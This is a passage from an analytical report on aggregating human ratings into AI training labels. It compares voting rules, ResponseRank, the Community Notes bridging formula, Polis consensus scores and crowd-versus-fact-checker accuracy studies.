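Their method describes every answer by a fixed list of features and assumes that person n values those features according to a list of weights, θₙ. A second list, ψ, summarises how much of each feature a model's choices deliver across all the questions it will face. The benefit to person n is the sum of the products of matching entries:

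benefit to person n = θₙ · ψ

The developer can then search for the model with the highest total benefit and add constraints, such as a limit on the harm to any one group. The developer still has to decide how much each person's benefit should count, because the mathematics does not determine this. The calculation also depends on whether the list of features captures what people care about.

Wojtowicz and colleagues link RLHF to a voting rule other than Borda, in which one rater picked at random decides. Under their assumptions, the trained model has the same average effect as this rule if raters choose consistently, each rater supplies the same share of labels on every question, and the model reproduces the split in the labels. In the three-answer example, a model that reproduces the split would give answer 3 rather than answer 1 in 31% of choices between them, while a model pushed towards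 the highest score would almost never do so. Group B's influence therefore depends on how hard the developer optimises as well as on how the reward model combines the labels.

### Merging rankings before training

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, collected three rankings of the replies to each message and merged them before training its reward model. It used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting rule that Tideman published in 1987. As Kilcher and colleagues describe it, the rule counts how many volunteers prefer each reply in every pair, then accepts the results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted.

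Suppose nine people rank three replies. Four prefer A to B to C, three prefer B to C to A, and two prefer C to A to B. The majorities form a cycle: B beats C by 7 to 2, A beats B by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Ranked pairs accepts the 7–2 result and then the 6–3 result, which together rank A above B above C. It skips the narrowest result, 5–4, because ranking C above A would contradict that order.

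Ranked pairs always chooses an option that beats every other one head to head, if one exists. It would therefore choose X in the example where Borda chose Y. It would also choose answer 1 in the three-answer table, so switching from Borda to ranked pairs does not help group B.

Three rankings are very few for this rule. If a majority of three volunteers prefers reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, every majority must be 2 to 1, and the final order depends on how the software breaks ties. The merged ranking also doesn't record the size of each majority. Kilcher and colleagues split it into pairs to train the reward model, which then learns from a 2–1 preference exactly as it does from a unanimous one.

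### Agreement as the strength of a preference

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) keeps some of the information that is lost when ratings are merged. It starts from the idea that a reward model would learn more if its training data included how strong each preference was. The method sorts small batches of comparisons by some sign of strength, such as how many raters agreed, and trains the model to predict both this order and the winner of each comparison.

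In a batch of two, for example, raters might have split 4–0 on one pair of answers and 3–1 on the other. Call the gaps between the reward model's scores for the winner and the loser s₁ for the unanimous pair and s₂ for the divided one. The probability that the model assigns to the correct order is:

P = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator represents a dummy comparison with a gap of zero, which must rank last. This requirement pushes both gaps above zero, so the model also learns which answer won. If the unanimous pair has a gap of 2 and the divided pair a gap of 1, P is 0.49. If the gaps are swapped, P is 0.22. Training therefore favours a wider gap where raters agree. With only one comparison in the batch, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

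The team tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language model answers, giving four ratings per pair. Using rater agreement as a sign of preference strength raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The new model matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.

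Other signs of strength were less useful. When Kaufmann and colleagues asked raters whether their preference was slight or clear, the gain was only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. They also tried response time, on the theory that people choose faster when they feel strongly, but it performed poorly. They suspected that the extra questions raters had to answer had obscured any pattern. Even randomly assigned strengths improved results on held-out MultiPref comparisons, so part of the gain on that test came from the training method. They did not help on RewardBench 2, which makes the 3-point gain there better evidence that agreement contains useful information.

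The 30% saving is in pairs, not ratings. A developer who already has four ratings per pair gets the benefit for free, but one who collects a single rating per pair would have to pay for three more. Kaufmann and colleagues also leave to future work whether these reward models produce better language models in large-scale training.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of how strongly people prefer an answer. Four people may all slightly prefer the same answer, while a 2–2 split may come from two pairs of people with strong and opposite views. In the Pell Grant example, most panels of four would favour leaving the grant out, many of them unanimously, even though the strongest preferences are for including it.

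Which raters agree also matters. Four raters drawn at random from the 100 in the three-answer table would all come from group A about 40% of the time. ResponseRank would treat their unanimous choice as a strong preference, just as it would if two of them had come from group B.

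## Combining ratings so that agreement across viewpoints counts

Bridging rules represent disagreement between raters in different ways. Community Notes uses a formula that places every rater along a line, while Polis and Remesh, two platforms for large public consultations, compare approval rates between groups.

### The Community Notes formula

Community Notes records a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then uses matrix factorisation, a method that explains each rating by a few numbers learned for the rater and a few learned for the item. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the paper that introduced the algorithm, predict each rating as:

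predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the global mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater intercept, which is higher for more generous raters.
- i_n is the note intercept, the part of the note's approval that viewpoint does not explain.
- f_u is the rater factor, the rater's position on the main axis of disagreement.
- f_n is the note factor, which is positive if the note appeals to raters with positive factors and negative if it appeals to the other side.

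Suppose μ is 0.4, the note has an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of 0.5, and a slightly generous rater has an intercept of 0.1. If the rater's factor is 0.4, the predicted rating is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.9. For an equally generous rater whose factor is −0.4, it is 0.5. The note's score is its intercept, 0.2. The difference between the two predicted ratings comes entirely from viewpoint and doesn't count towards that score.

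The algorithm adjusts all the numbers together to make this total as small as possible:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The first part is the prediction error. The other two are penalties, which keep each number near zero unless the ratings justify a larger one. The penalty on an intercept is five times the penalty on a factor of the same size, so the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can before attributing them to a note's general helpfulness. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalties this way because they worried more about showing a bad note than about missing a good one.

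In the 2022 version, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 counts as helpful, and X shows it to everyone. A note at −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and anything in between "needs more ratings". X also limits the note factor, which excludes notes that lean heavily to one side. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic rule as an absolute value below 0.5.

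The algorithm runs twice. After the first run, it drops anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many unpopular notes. These filters removed about half of the raters in the pilot data. Like the reliability weights of Dawid and Skene, the first filter treats dissent from the consensus as poor work. A group that often rejects notes everyone else likes could lose much of its influence before the algorithm calculates the final scores.

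### A line through the ratings

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, describes the calculation for a single note as fitting a straight line. The calculation takes the raters' numbers as given, subtracts the global mean and each rater's generosity from the ratings, and plots what is left against the rater factor. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note factor, and its height where the rater factor is zero is the note intercept.

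The same approach applies to the three-answer table, with 80 raters in group A and 20 in group B. We can place group A at −0.5 and group B at +0.5 on the viewpoint scale, assume that both are equally generous, and ignore the penalties. The line for answer 1 falls from 95% approval to 20%, and its height at zero on the scale is 57.5%. The line for answer 2 rises from 65% to 70%, with a height of 67.5% at zero, and the line for answer 3 rises from 30% to 90%, with a height of 60%. Answer 2 wins, and answer 1, which won the vote count, comes last. These heights still include the global mean, so they can't be compared with the 0.40 threshold. Group size makes no difference, because the line passes through each group's average whether the group has 20 members or 80.

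The outcome depends on where zero is. If every rater moves the same distance along the axis, the algorithm can adjust the note intercepts so that all its predictions stay the same. The ratings alone therefore can't determine where zero is. With group A at −0.2 and group B at +0.8, the average rater would be at zero, and the three lines would cross zero at 80%, 66% and 42%, the same percentages as in a vote count.

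The penalties determine where zero falls on the scale of rater factors. The penalty on rater factors pulls the average rater towards zero, which moves the scores closer to a vote count. The penalty on note intercepts pulls zero towards the point where the notes' scores differ least, which for these three answers gives group A 53% of the weight and group B 47%. The heavier penalty on intercepts therefore helps make the method a bridging algorithm instead of a poll.

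If everyone who rated a note is on the same side of zero, the note's height at zero is a guess about people who have not rated it. X now also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.

### Notes with few ratings

A note can reach 0.40 only if it has approval from both sides and enough ratings to overcome the penalty on its intercept. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that this penalty stays the same however many ratings the note has, while each new rating adds evidence that can push the intercept away from zero.

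The size of the effect can be calculated from details in Selvam and colleagues' paper. X scales the penalty by the average number of ratings per note across the whole dataset, which was about 69 in January 2025. At the original setting of 0.15, the penalty has the same effect as adding about ten imaginary ratings to every note, each equal to what the model would expect for a note with an intercept of zero. Suppose raters divide evenly between the two sides and rate a note 0.6 higher than that on average. With ten ratings, the note scores 0.6 × 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.30, and X doesn't show it. With 100 ratings, it scores 0.6 × 100 / (100 + 10) = 0.55, and X shows it.

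Li and Bakker ran into this when they built an AI system to write notes on X and compared its notes with human ones. To make the comparison fair, they recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, which left about eight ratings per note. The share of notes that qualified for display fell from 18.0% to 1.9% for human notes and from 13.1% to 2.4% for AI notes. The smaller sample also covered fewer posts, but Li and Bakker attribute the fall to the lost ratings. A developer who trained a model on these scores would partly teach it to imitate notes that many people happened to see.

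Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm on sparse ratings by simulating notes and raters whose true helpfulness and bias they knew. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. When ratings were as sparse as on X, it withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes in every condition, and more than 80% when some raters were much more generous than others. When the notes were highly polarised and the raters were not, almost 80% of published notes were unhelpful.

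These percentages depend on how the team made its simulated raters behave, so they are not estimates of X's real error rate. They are better evidence that the method needs dense ratings and that its accuracy depends on which raters rate which notes. Both kinds of error became less common when raters tended to choose notes from the opposing side.

### Multiplying approval rates or taking the lowest

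Polis, which the Taiwanese government has used to consult the public on digital policy, sorts participants into groups instead of placing them on a line. Participants write short comments and vote on one another's. The software uses these votes to form the groups, which The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* defines as sets of people who tend to agree with each other. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues write in *Polis* that the software is more likely to show a comment if it is new, helps build consensus, or would help reveal where a participant stands.

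Polis then scores each comment by its group-informed consensus:

group-informed consensus = approval rate in group 1 × approval rate in group 2 × …

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the method as a way to counter the "tyranny of the majority". It also suggests calculating each group's approval rate after adding 1 to the number of people who agree and 2 to the number who voted. If two people in a group vote and both disagree, the group's rate is then 1/4. Without the adjustment, the rate would be zero, and so would the product of all the groups' rates. A group with no votes gets a rate of 1/2, so missing votes pull a comment's score towards the middle, whereas on X they pull a note's score towards zero.

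A simpler rule scores an item by its approval rate in whichever group likes it least:

score = the lowest approval rate in any group

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues used this rule on Remesh with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders during the war in Gaza (*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, 2025). MaxMin-RLHF, proposed in 2024, applies the same idea to training language models by trying to raise the score of the worst-served group.

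The table below compares the rules on the three earlier answers and on a fourth, which everyone in group A and 40% of group B approve of.

| | Group A | Group B | Vote count | Line at zero | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 95% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.575 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Answer 2 | 65% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.675 | 0.455 | 0.65 |
| Answer 3 | 30% | 90% | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
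| Answer 4 | 100% | 40% | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Among the first three answers, answer 2 wins under every bridging rule. Answer 4 beats it on the line but loses on the other two. The line averages the two groups, so answer 4's 35 extra points of approval in group A outweigh the 30 it loses in group B. The product gives less credit for lopsided approval, and the minimum counts only group B's approval of answer 4. X's limit on the note factor can partly guard against this. With the groups at −0.5 and +0.5, the line for answer 4 has a slope of −0.6, steep enough to exclude it.

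With the product, the winner can depend on the number of groups, even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose the software splits group A into two halves with identical opinions. Answer 2 now scores 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.30 and answer 4 scores 1 × 1 × 0.40 = 0.40, so answer 4 wins. A developer who uses this rule needs a good reason for the number of groups.

Splitting a group into identical halves doesn't change the minimum, but adding more groups causes problems. Konya and colleagues point out that if the list includes divisions by age, gender and religiosity, a statement that bridges the most important divide can fail, possibly by mistake, because of one subgroup. Suppose 70% of people in each of ten groups support a statement, and ten people from each group vote on it. There is about an 80% chance that measured support will be 50% or less in at least one group.

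To reduce this risk, Konya and colleagues shortlisted statements that did well on either the minimum or a version of the Community Notes formula. An AI model condensed the shortlist, human experts reviewed the result, and the participants voted again. Every statement in the final set had the support of at least 84% of the participants on each side. The second vote is a useful safeguard because it measures agreement directly instead of inferring it from a formula. But the participants were all peacebuilders, so their agreement is weak evidence of how other Israelis and Palestinians would have voted.

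### What the axis measures

Baxter and colleagues say they did not define the axis politically, but it still looks political. Li and Bakker report that negative rater factors correspond closely to left-leaning rating patterns and positive factors to right-leaning ones.

Wojcik and colleagues tested whether people outside the system also found notes helpful when contributors on both sides of this axis did. In December 2021 they showed notes to a sample of Twitter users who were not contributors. Democrats rated the bridging algorithm's notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, including the pilot's 84% vote rule, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful. The team had also used this survey to choose between algorithms, so some of the bridging algorithm's advantage may have been luck. A second survey, in April 2022, included only notes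 that the chosen algorithm had scored highly. Although opposing contributors had approved of these notes, nearly 80% of Democrats found them helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

People can also disagree in ways that a left–right axis does not capture. Suppose secular people make up 60% of the left and 60% of the right. One answer pleases every secular person and no religious one, so its approval is 60% on both sides. Another pleases 55% of people in every group. Neither answer's approval varies along the left–right axis, so the formula only counts votes. The first answer wins by 60% to 55%, and the formula gives the religious minority no protection.

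This is the main reason to use more dimensions, and it applies especially to chatbot answers. The Community Alignment team needed two dimensions to describe how people's values differed, and neither was simply left against right. In *Bridging Systems*, a research programme for the field, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) also warn that models of this type may be too simple for the range of views they are supposed to represent, and that bridging one divide may make others worse.

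X has considered adding dimensions. When Wojcik and colleagues tried a second dimension, their typical error in predicting unseen ratings fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. They kept one dimension because their dataset was small and the results were easier to interpret, but they expected to add more as the number of contributors grew. The dataset has since grown from about 160,000 ratings to 127 million, but X's production system still uses one dimension.

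Selvam and colleagues now give a different reason for using only one dimension. A second dimension might separate people by their taste in writing style, tone or humour. The algorithm would then attribute approval of a witty note to taste, so the note would need support from people who dislike jokes to score well. They say one dimension works in practice because it captures the main axis of disagreement, which is typically political.

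This objection is reasonable when an algorithm finds the extra dimensions by itself, but less persuasive when people choose them. Konya and colleagues picked demographic categories that they expected to reflect the relevant divisions, and had representatives of all sides review the questions. A developer who does this has to defend the choice of categories. Accepting whatever axis the ratings produce is also a choice, but one that is harder for outsiders to notice.

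The problem is more serious when a system moves to a new country. In the Latin American countries where Meta is testing Community Notes, the deepest divisions may concern a particular leader, a region or the role of the church. If an algorithm learned its axis mainly from American ratings, Bolivian raters who disagree about local politics might all end up near zero on it. The algorithm would then attribute almost none of their ratings to viewpoint, and the largest local faction would decide which notes appear. Learning a separate axis from each country's ratings would avoid this, but small countries may not have enough ratings to do it reliably. The problem can also arise within a country when a topic divides people along unusual lines, as a dispute between renters and homeowners might.

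### Whether each side should count equally

When two groups of different sizes have equal influence, each member of the smaller group has more influence than each member of the larger one. In the three-answer table, one person in group B affects the height of the line as much as four people in group A. If the groups had 95 and five members, the ratio would be 19 to one. The minimum rule goes further, because the score is simply the less satisfied group's approval rate.

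Konya and colleagues had good reason to accept this, because they expected different numbers of people from each side to take part and did not want to turn anyone away to make the numbers equal. Participants also had to trust that the other side could not tilt the results in its favour. A vote count would defeat the purpose if the aim is to find statements that both communities can endorse.

The argument is weaker when one side is wrong. If one camp likes a well-sourced correction and the other rejects it, the formula keeps it hidden. Coleman, who runs Community Notes, defends this in the interview with Baxter and colleagues. He doubts that a correct note is worth showing if it will not inform people, and suggests that notes that seem biased could reduce trust in the whole system. That policy is plausible for a platform, which can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot asked about the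 same claim usually has to say something. If its developer treats a low bridging score as a sign of a bad answer, the model may learn to avoid facts that one side dislikes.

Bridging can also reward answers merely for being inoffensive. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that it might mainly promote harmless material such as cat videos, which people on all sides enjoy without improving their political understanding. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a vague answer to a contentious question. Approval rates, like Borda counts, don't measure strength of feeling, so a bland answer that satisfies 70% of each side scores higher than a substantive one that delights 65% of each side.

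They reply that bridging aims to increase understanding and trust across divides, not to move everyone to the centre or remove conflict, so people can go on disagreeing. Someone can approve of a fair summary of the case for gun control and still oppose gun control. They regard approval from diverse groups as a promising sign of bridging but not a complete measure of it, and recommend tracking several measures at once. This answers the charge that bridging is bland in principle, but it doesn't help a developer whose only label is an approval rating.

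Social media feeds usually rank posts by engagement, which can reward outrage. Ovadya and Thorburn argue that critics should weigh the risks of bridging against the risks of leaving those feeds as they are. For training labels, the usual alternative to bridging is a pooled vote, which doesn't particularly reward outrage, so the case for bridging labels depends more on fairness to the smaller group.

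That fairness covers only the groups that the method recognises. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority shared by some people on the left and right. Suppose the minority makes up 10% of each side, and everyone except its members approves of an answer that insults it. The answer scores 0.90 on the line, 0.81 on the product and 0.90 on the minimum, which is better than any answer in the table. If the developer had counted the minority as a separate group, both the product and the minimum would have been zero. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that bridging may need extra constraints for cases like this, and note that many people would object to bridging some divides at all, for example with groups that do not respect human rights.

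They also cite an argument that destructive conflict can drive social change, in which case reducing it has a downside. A campaign for an unpopular right would score badly under all three rules as long as one side rejected it. A model trained on such scores would tend to favour whatever both sides already accept, and the developer would have to decide separately whether that acceptance is a good enough reason to prefer an answer.

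## Checking whether the labels track truth

Bridging measures approval, not accuracy. To find out how well crowds judge accuracy, researchers have had professional fact-checkers assess the same material.

### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested crowd ratings on 207 news articles from Facebook. Facebook's systems had selected the articles as widely shared, likely to be misleading, or about civic or health topics. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The crowd was 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk, who each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Each rating took about 36 seconds on average.

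The three fact-checkers all gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on only 49.3% of articles, and the accuracy scores they gave had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team used that correlation as the standard for the crowd. When a politically balanced group of eight raters could see who had published the article, their average score had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 raters, the correlation was 0.66, which is significantly higher.

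This doesn't mean that 22 amateurs beat a professional. An average of three fact-checkers is steadier than any one of them, so it is easier to agree with. If three fact-checkers correlate with one another at 0.62, an equally good fourth would correlate with their average at:

0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.72

By this measure, the crowd did slightly worse than one more professional would have, but it was far cheaper, at about 90 cents for ten ratings.

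The crowd was less accurate on articles that the fact-checkers disagreed about. A crowd of 26 people who could see each article's publisher rated a true article above one that was not true 86% of the time. That figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and between 74% and 78% for the others.

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reported a less favourable result. The team took popular new articles from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-aligned sources known for publishing false stories. About 90 Americans and a panel of fact-checkers from major news outlets evaluated each article within 72 hours of publication, producing 12,883 lay ratings of 135 articles. Published fact-checks were unlikely to exist that soon, so the team treated the panel's most common verdict as correct.

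A single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. When a crowd's most common answer was taken as its verdict, the match rate stayed below 63%, even for politically balanced crowds, and reached 64% for crowds of people who knew a lot about politics. Machine-learning models that took the crowd's ratings as inputs reached at most 68%, on a set of articles where the fact-checker benchmark was 69.4%. With so few articles, chance could easily produce a gap that small, but the ten-point gap for crowds judged by their most common answer is harder to attribute to chance.

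In *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021), the same team identified three main differences between the two studies. Allen's articles came from both mainstream and unreliable sources, many were months or years old, and raters saw only the headline and opening lines. Godel's raters read whole articles from unreliable sources while the news was fresh.

The choice of articles probably matters most. Godel's team mentions a preliminary finding of its own that ordinary people judge mainstream news much more accurately than news from low-quality sources. Fresh claims from such sources are the ones a developer would most want to label cheaply. Allen and colleagues also ran their analysis on headlines that researchers had selected for an earlier study, and the crowd did substantially better on these than on Facebook's articles. Because a crowd's accuracy depends so heavily on what it judges, a developer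 can't apply either study's figures to a new dataset.

*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compares crowd ratings with the verdicts of two professional fact-checkers, PolitiFact in the United States and RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia. Crowds agreed with the experts about equally well on scales with three, six or about a hundred levels, except that the hundred-level scale gave different results on the Australian statements. The choice of expert may matter more than the choice of scale. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that crowds' credibility ratings follow journalists' ratings more closely than scientists'.

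Allen's and Godel's teams balanced some of their crowds politically, but neither used a bridging algorithm. Their results show what a mixed crowd knows on average, which is different from what people who usually disagree all approve of.

### How accurate Community Notes are

The most favourable evidence about the notes themselves concerns COVID-19 vaccines. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* describes a study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2024. The team found 657 notes on COVID-19 vaccination among 45,783 written between December 2022 and December 2023, and evaluated a random sample of 205 with help from an infectious disease doctor and a virologist. They judged 97.5% entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and one note (0.5%) inaccurate. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly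 accurate, credible, researchers say*, the evaluators agreed on accuracy 96% of the time before discussing their differences.

A sample of 205 puts the accuracy of vaccine notes between about 94% and 99%. But vaccine notes made up only 1.4% of the total, and they had unusual advantages. Their writers could draw on years of published research, and one member of the team said the notes typically addressed obvious misinformation. Someone correcting a rumour about today's vote count may have no published source to cite. Neither account makes clear whether X had displayed every note in the sample, so the figure may not apply to displayed notes.

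A stricter test gives a lower figure, even for health. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) uses an AI-based system to check whether notes on health misinformation are relevant and whether their sources support them. Among notes that people had rated helpful, 11.7% failed the relevance check and 14.0% failed the correctness check. Two human experts then examined 89 notes the system considered relevant but incorrect. They attributed the errors to claims the cited source didn't support, distorted readings of the source, and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. A true note can fail this test because it cites the wrong page, so the 14.0% doesn't contradict the JAMA result. But it suggests that raters often approve of a citation without checking it.

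A note can also be accurate when the post above it is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) examines posts that X users had asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to verify. Of the notes displayed on posts that Grok judged true, 37.4% dealt with framing, missing context, outdated information or minor details, and did not dispute the central claim. A developer who labels every post that carries a note as false would mislabel these posts.

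Some notes also rely on professional fact-checkers. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that 7% of helpful notes in English link to a professional fact-check, compared with 1% of notes rated not helpful. When a contributor has copied a fact-checker's conclusion, the crowd agrees with experts partly because it is repeating them. The notes could become less accurate if contributors had fewer professional fact-checks to cite.

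### Notes without a verdict

Studies of displayed notes leave out most of what contributors write. Selvam and colleagues report that, of the 1.85 million notes in the data up to January 2025, X's algorithm had rated 7.9% helpful and 4.0% not helpful, while the other 88.1% had no verdict. If a developer used the helpful notes as good examples and all the others as bad ones, about 96% of the bad examples would be notes with no verdict.

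R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* gives two main reasons why notes remain undecided. Some get too few ratings, while others get plenty, but mostly from one side, and the algorithm withholds them in case raters on the other side come to agree. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team at X, reports that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, the effective minimum for display.

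X deliberately built its Notable Post Model to learn, in part, which posts attract raters. The model predicts whether a post will get a displayed note, using information such as views, reposts and the author's follower count. It skips some posts because too few people will see them, which saves volunteers' time. A developer who wanted a truth detector could train the same kind of model by accident. When X grades AI programs that write notes, it avoids this mistake by leaving out any note with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict, so a program doesn't lose marks for writing about an obscure post.

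Whether X displays a note depends on the note's subject as well as its audience. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, found that X displayed 12% of notes that called a post misleading. In the United States it displayed 39.0% of notes about scams and impersonation, 11.7% of those about the war in Ukraine, 6.0% of those about presidential candidates and parties, and 5.5% of those about Israel and Palestine. Suppose a developer had 100 accurate notes about scams and 100 about candidates, and X displayed them at these rates. If the developer counted undecided notes as bad, the training data would label 61 of the accurate notes about scams and 94 of those about candidates as bad, and a model trained on it would learn to rate corrections about politics too low.

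Discarding the undecided notes avoids these false negatives and leaves about 218,000 notes, two-thirds of them rated helpful. These notes come disproportionately from popular posts and from subjects on which the two sides agree, so a model that does well on them may do badly elsewhere. R Street's projection has the same weakness. R Street estimates that 6,193 of 7,040 AI-written notes with too few ratings would have been rated helpful if more people had rated them. This assumes that each AI writer's unrated notes are as good as its rated ones, but raters may have skipped some of them because they were dull or unnecessary.

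Raters may mark a note "not helpful" even when it is accurate. Their most common reason for rejecting AI-written notes was that the post didn't need one, which they cited in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings. R Street describes a note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character under a post that was only making a joke.

Anyone who downloads the ratings too early will also record slow notes as failures, but a developer can wait for the labels to settle. Between January and March 2025, half of the notes that X eventually displayed had qualified within about 15 hours of the original post. Averages are much longer because some notes take days. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on the company's content decisions, cited an average of 65.7 hours from one analysis of X in its 2026 review of Meta's plans to take Community Notes abroad. The Board also noted that the status of a published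 note can change for two weeks, according to The Decoder.

Waiting does not help with posts that never get a note. The Board pointed to five accounts that spread false information about the 2024 riots in Southport, England. Only one of 1,060 posts from these accounts had a note. Meta published only about 900 notes in the first six months of its American programme, while professional fact-checkers enabled it to label about 35 million Facebook posts in the EU over the same period. This comparison exaggerates the difference in effort, because Meta can apply one fact-check to many copies of a claim, but it fairly indicates how many posts each system reached.

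Figures from *Fact-check?* suggest that a missing note is very weak evidence that a post is true. Of the posts that Grok judged false, 25.4% received a note that called them misleading, and 27.5% of those had such a note displayed. This means that 7.0% of all posts judged false had such a note displayed, compared with 1.6% of posts judged true. If half of all posts were false, a displayed note would raise the probability that a post is false from 50% to 82%, but the absence of one would lower it only to 49%. These figures are rough because Grok makes mistakes, but errors of ordinary size would not change the conclusion about missing notes.

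### Where agreement and truth diverge

Missing labels would matter less if the labels that do exist were wrong only at random. Several kinds of error are systematic.

People on both sides may share a false belief or a prejudice, and bridging then rewards it. The Oversight Board raised this concern about harmful notes on minorities. A group of South Asian organisations gave the Board evidence that this was already happening in Community Notes in India, where political divisions overlap with religion, language and caste.

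The reverse error occurs when one side rejects something true. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that a late update had added 24,000 votes and that Spencer Pratt, the leading conservative challenger, had received none of them. One post got 4.6 million views. Dozens of people wrote notes correcting the claim. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, reports that none reached consensus because raters could not agree on verifiable facts. Ordinary partisanship is enough to produce this pattern in the data, though a coordinated group that votes down accurate notes can also produce it.

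Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that Community Notes fails on the most polarising content by design. This fairly describes what the algorithm leaves out, but it is less clearly a criticism of the labels it does produce, because a note that passes despite strong partisan feeling may be especially reliable. Nobody has shown whether such notes are more reliable, and the JAMA study can't answer this because it covered only one subject.

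Raters also approve of qualities other than accuracy. When they called AI-written notes helpful, the reasons they selected most often were that the note addressed the claim directly, provided important context, was clearly written, cited good sources and used unbiased language. An inaccurate note can have most of these qualities, and a model trained on the ratings could learn to imitate them.

Ease of checking has a similar effect. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) examines the reasons raters gave for their verdicts on notes. When a post's claims were harder to check, raters more often complained that the note missed key points, but they did not call it incorrect more often. The effect is small, but if it is real, notes that cleanly rebut simple falsehoods will be over-represented among the positive labels, and a correction that has to explain a complicated statistic will score lower even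 if it is entirely true.

### When the majority is wrong

Sometimes a minority knows the answer and knows that most people will get it wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a way to find such minorities without an answer key. Raters answer a question and predict how other people will answer it. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks whichever answer got more votes than people predicted.

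For example, many people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg can guess that most others will say Philadelphia, so they predict a high vote for an answer they reject. If 60% of people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, but the average prediction is 75%, then "no" gets 40% when people expected 25%. The rule correctly picks "no" because it is more popular than expected.

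Suppose everyone understands that 90% of people would answer yes if yes were correct, and that 60% would still answer yes if it were not, because Philadelphia is the more famous city. Nobody is completely certain which answer is correct, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 60% and 90% and might average 75%. The correct answer is no, so only 60% actually vote yes. No therefore gets 40% of the vote, more than the predicted 25%, because the predictions allow for the possibility that yes is correct.

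In tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made fewer errors than a majority vote. It needs a question with a correct answer, a large enough group, and honest answers and predictions. Some people must have better information than the rest, and everyone must have a similar idea of how the vote would split in each case. If nearly everyone shares a misconception and nobody knows better, the predictions don't help identify the correct answer.

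The assumption of shared understanding is especially doubtful in political disputes. Suppose yes is correct and 60% of people say so. The yes camp mostly talks to people who agree with it and predicts that 95% will say yes, while the no camp predicts 45%. The average prediction is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45% = 75%. That is higher than the actual 60%, so the rule picks no and overturns a correct majority. The numbers are the same as in the Philadelphia example, but the conclusion is wrong because people are mistaken about how others will answer, not about the question itself. A developer would have to test the rule on each type of claim before relying on it.

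The second question would also lengthen every rating task. Community Notes does not ask its contributors to predict one another's ratings, and the PRISM, Community Alignment and OpenAssistant datasets contain no such predictions. A developer can't apply the rule to those labels and would have to collect new ones.

### Checking a sample against expert judgment

However a developer combines the ratings, they need people who can research the claims to find out how often the labels are wrong. Experts can judge a sample of the items, though not all of them.

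The sample has to include undecided and rejected items as well as successful ones. It should also cover each subject, language and time period that the developer plans to use, with enough notes that help and hurt each political side to reveal a difference in error rates. Very recent claims should form their own group, since the crowds Godel studied struggled with fresh news.

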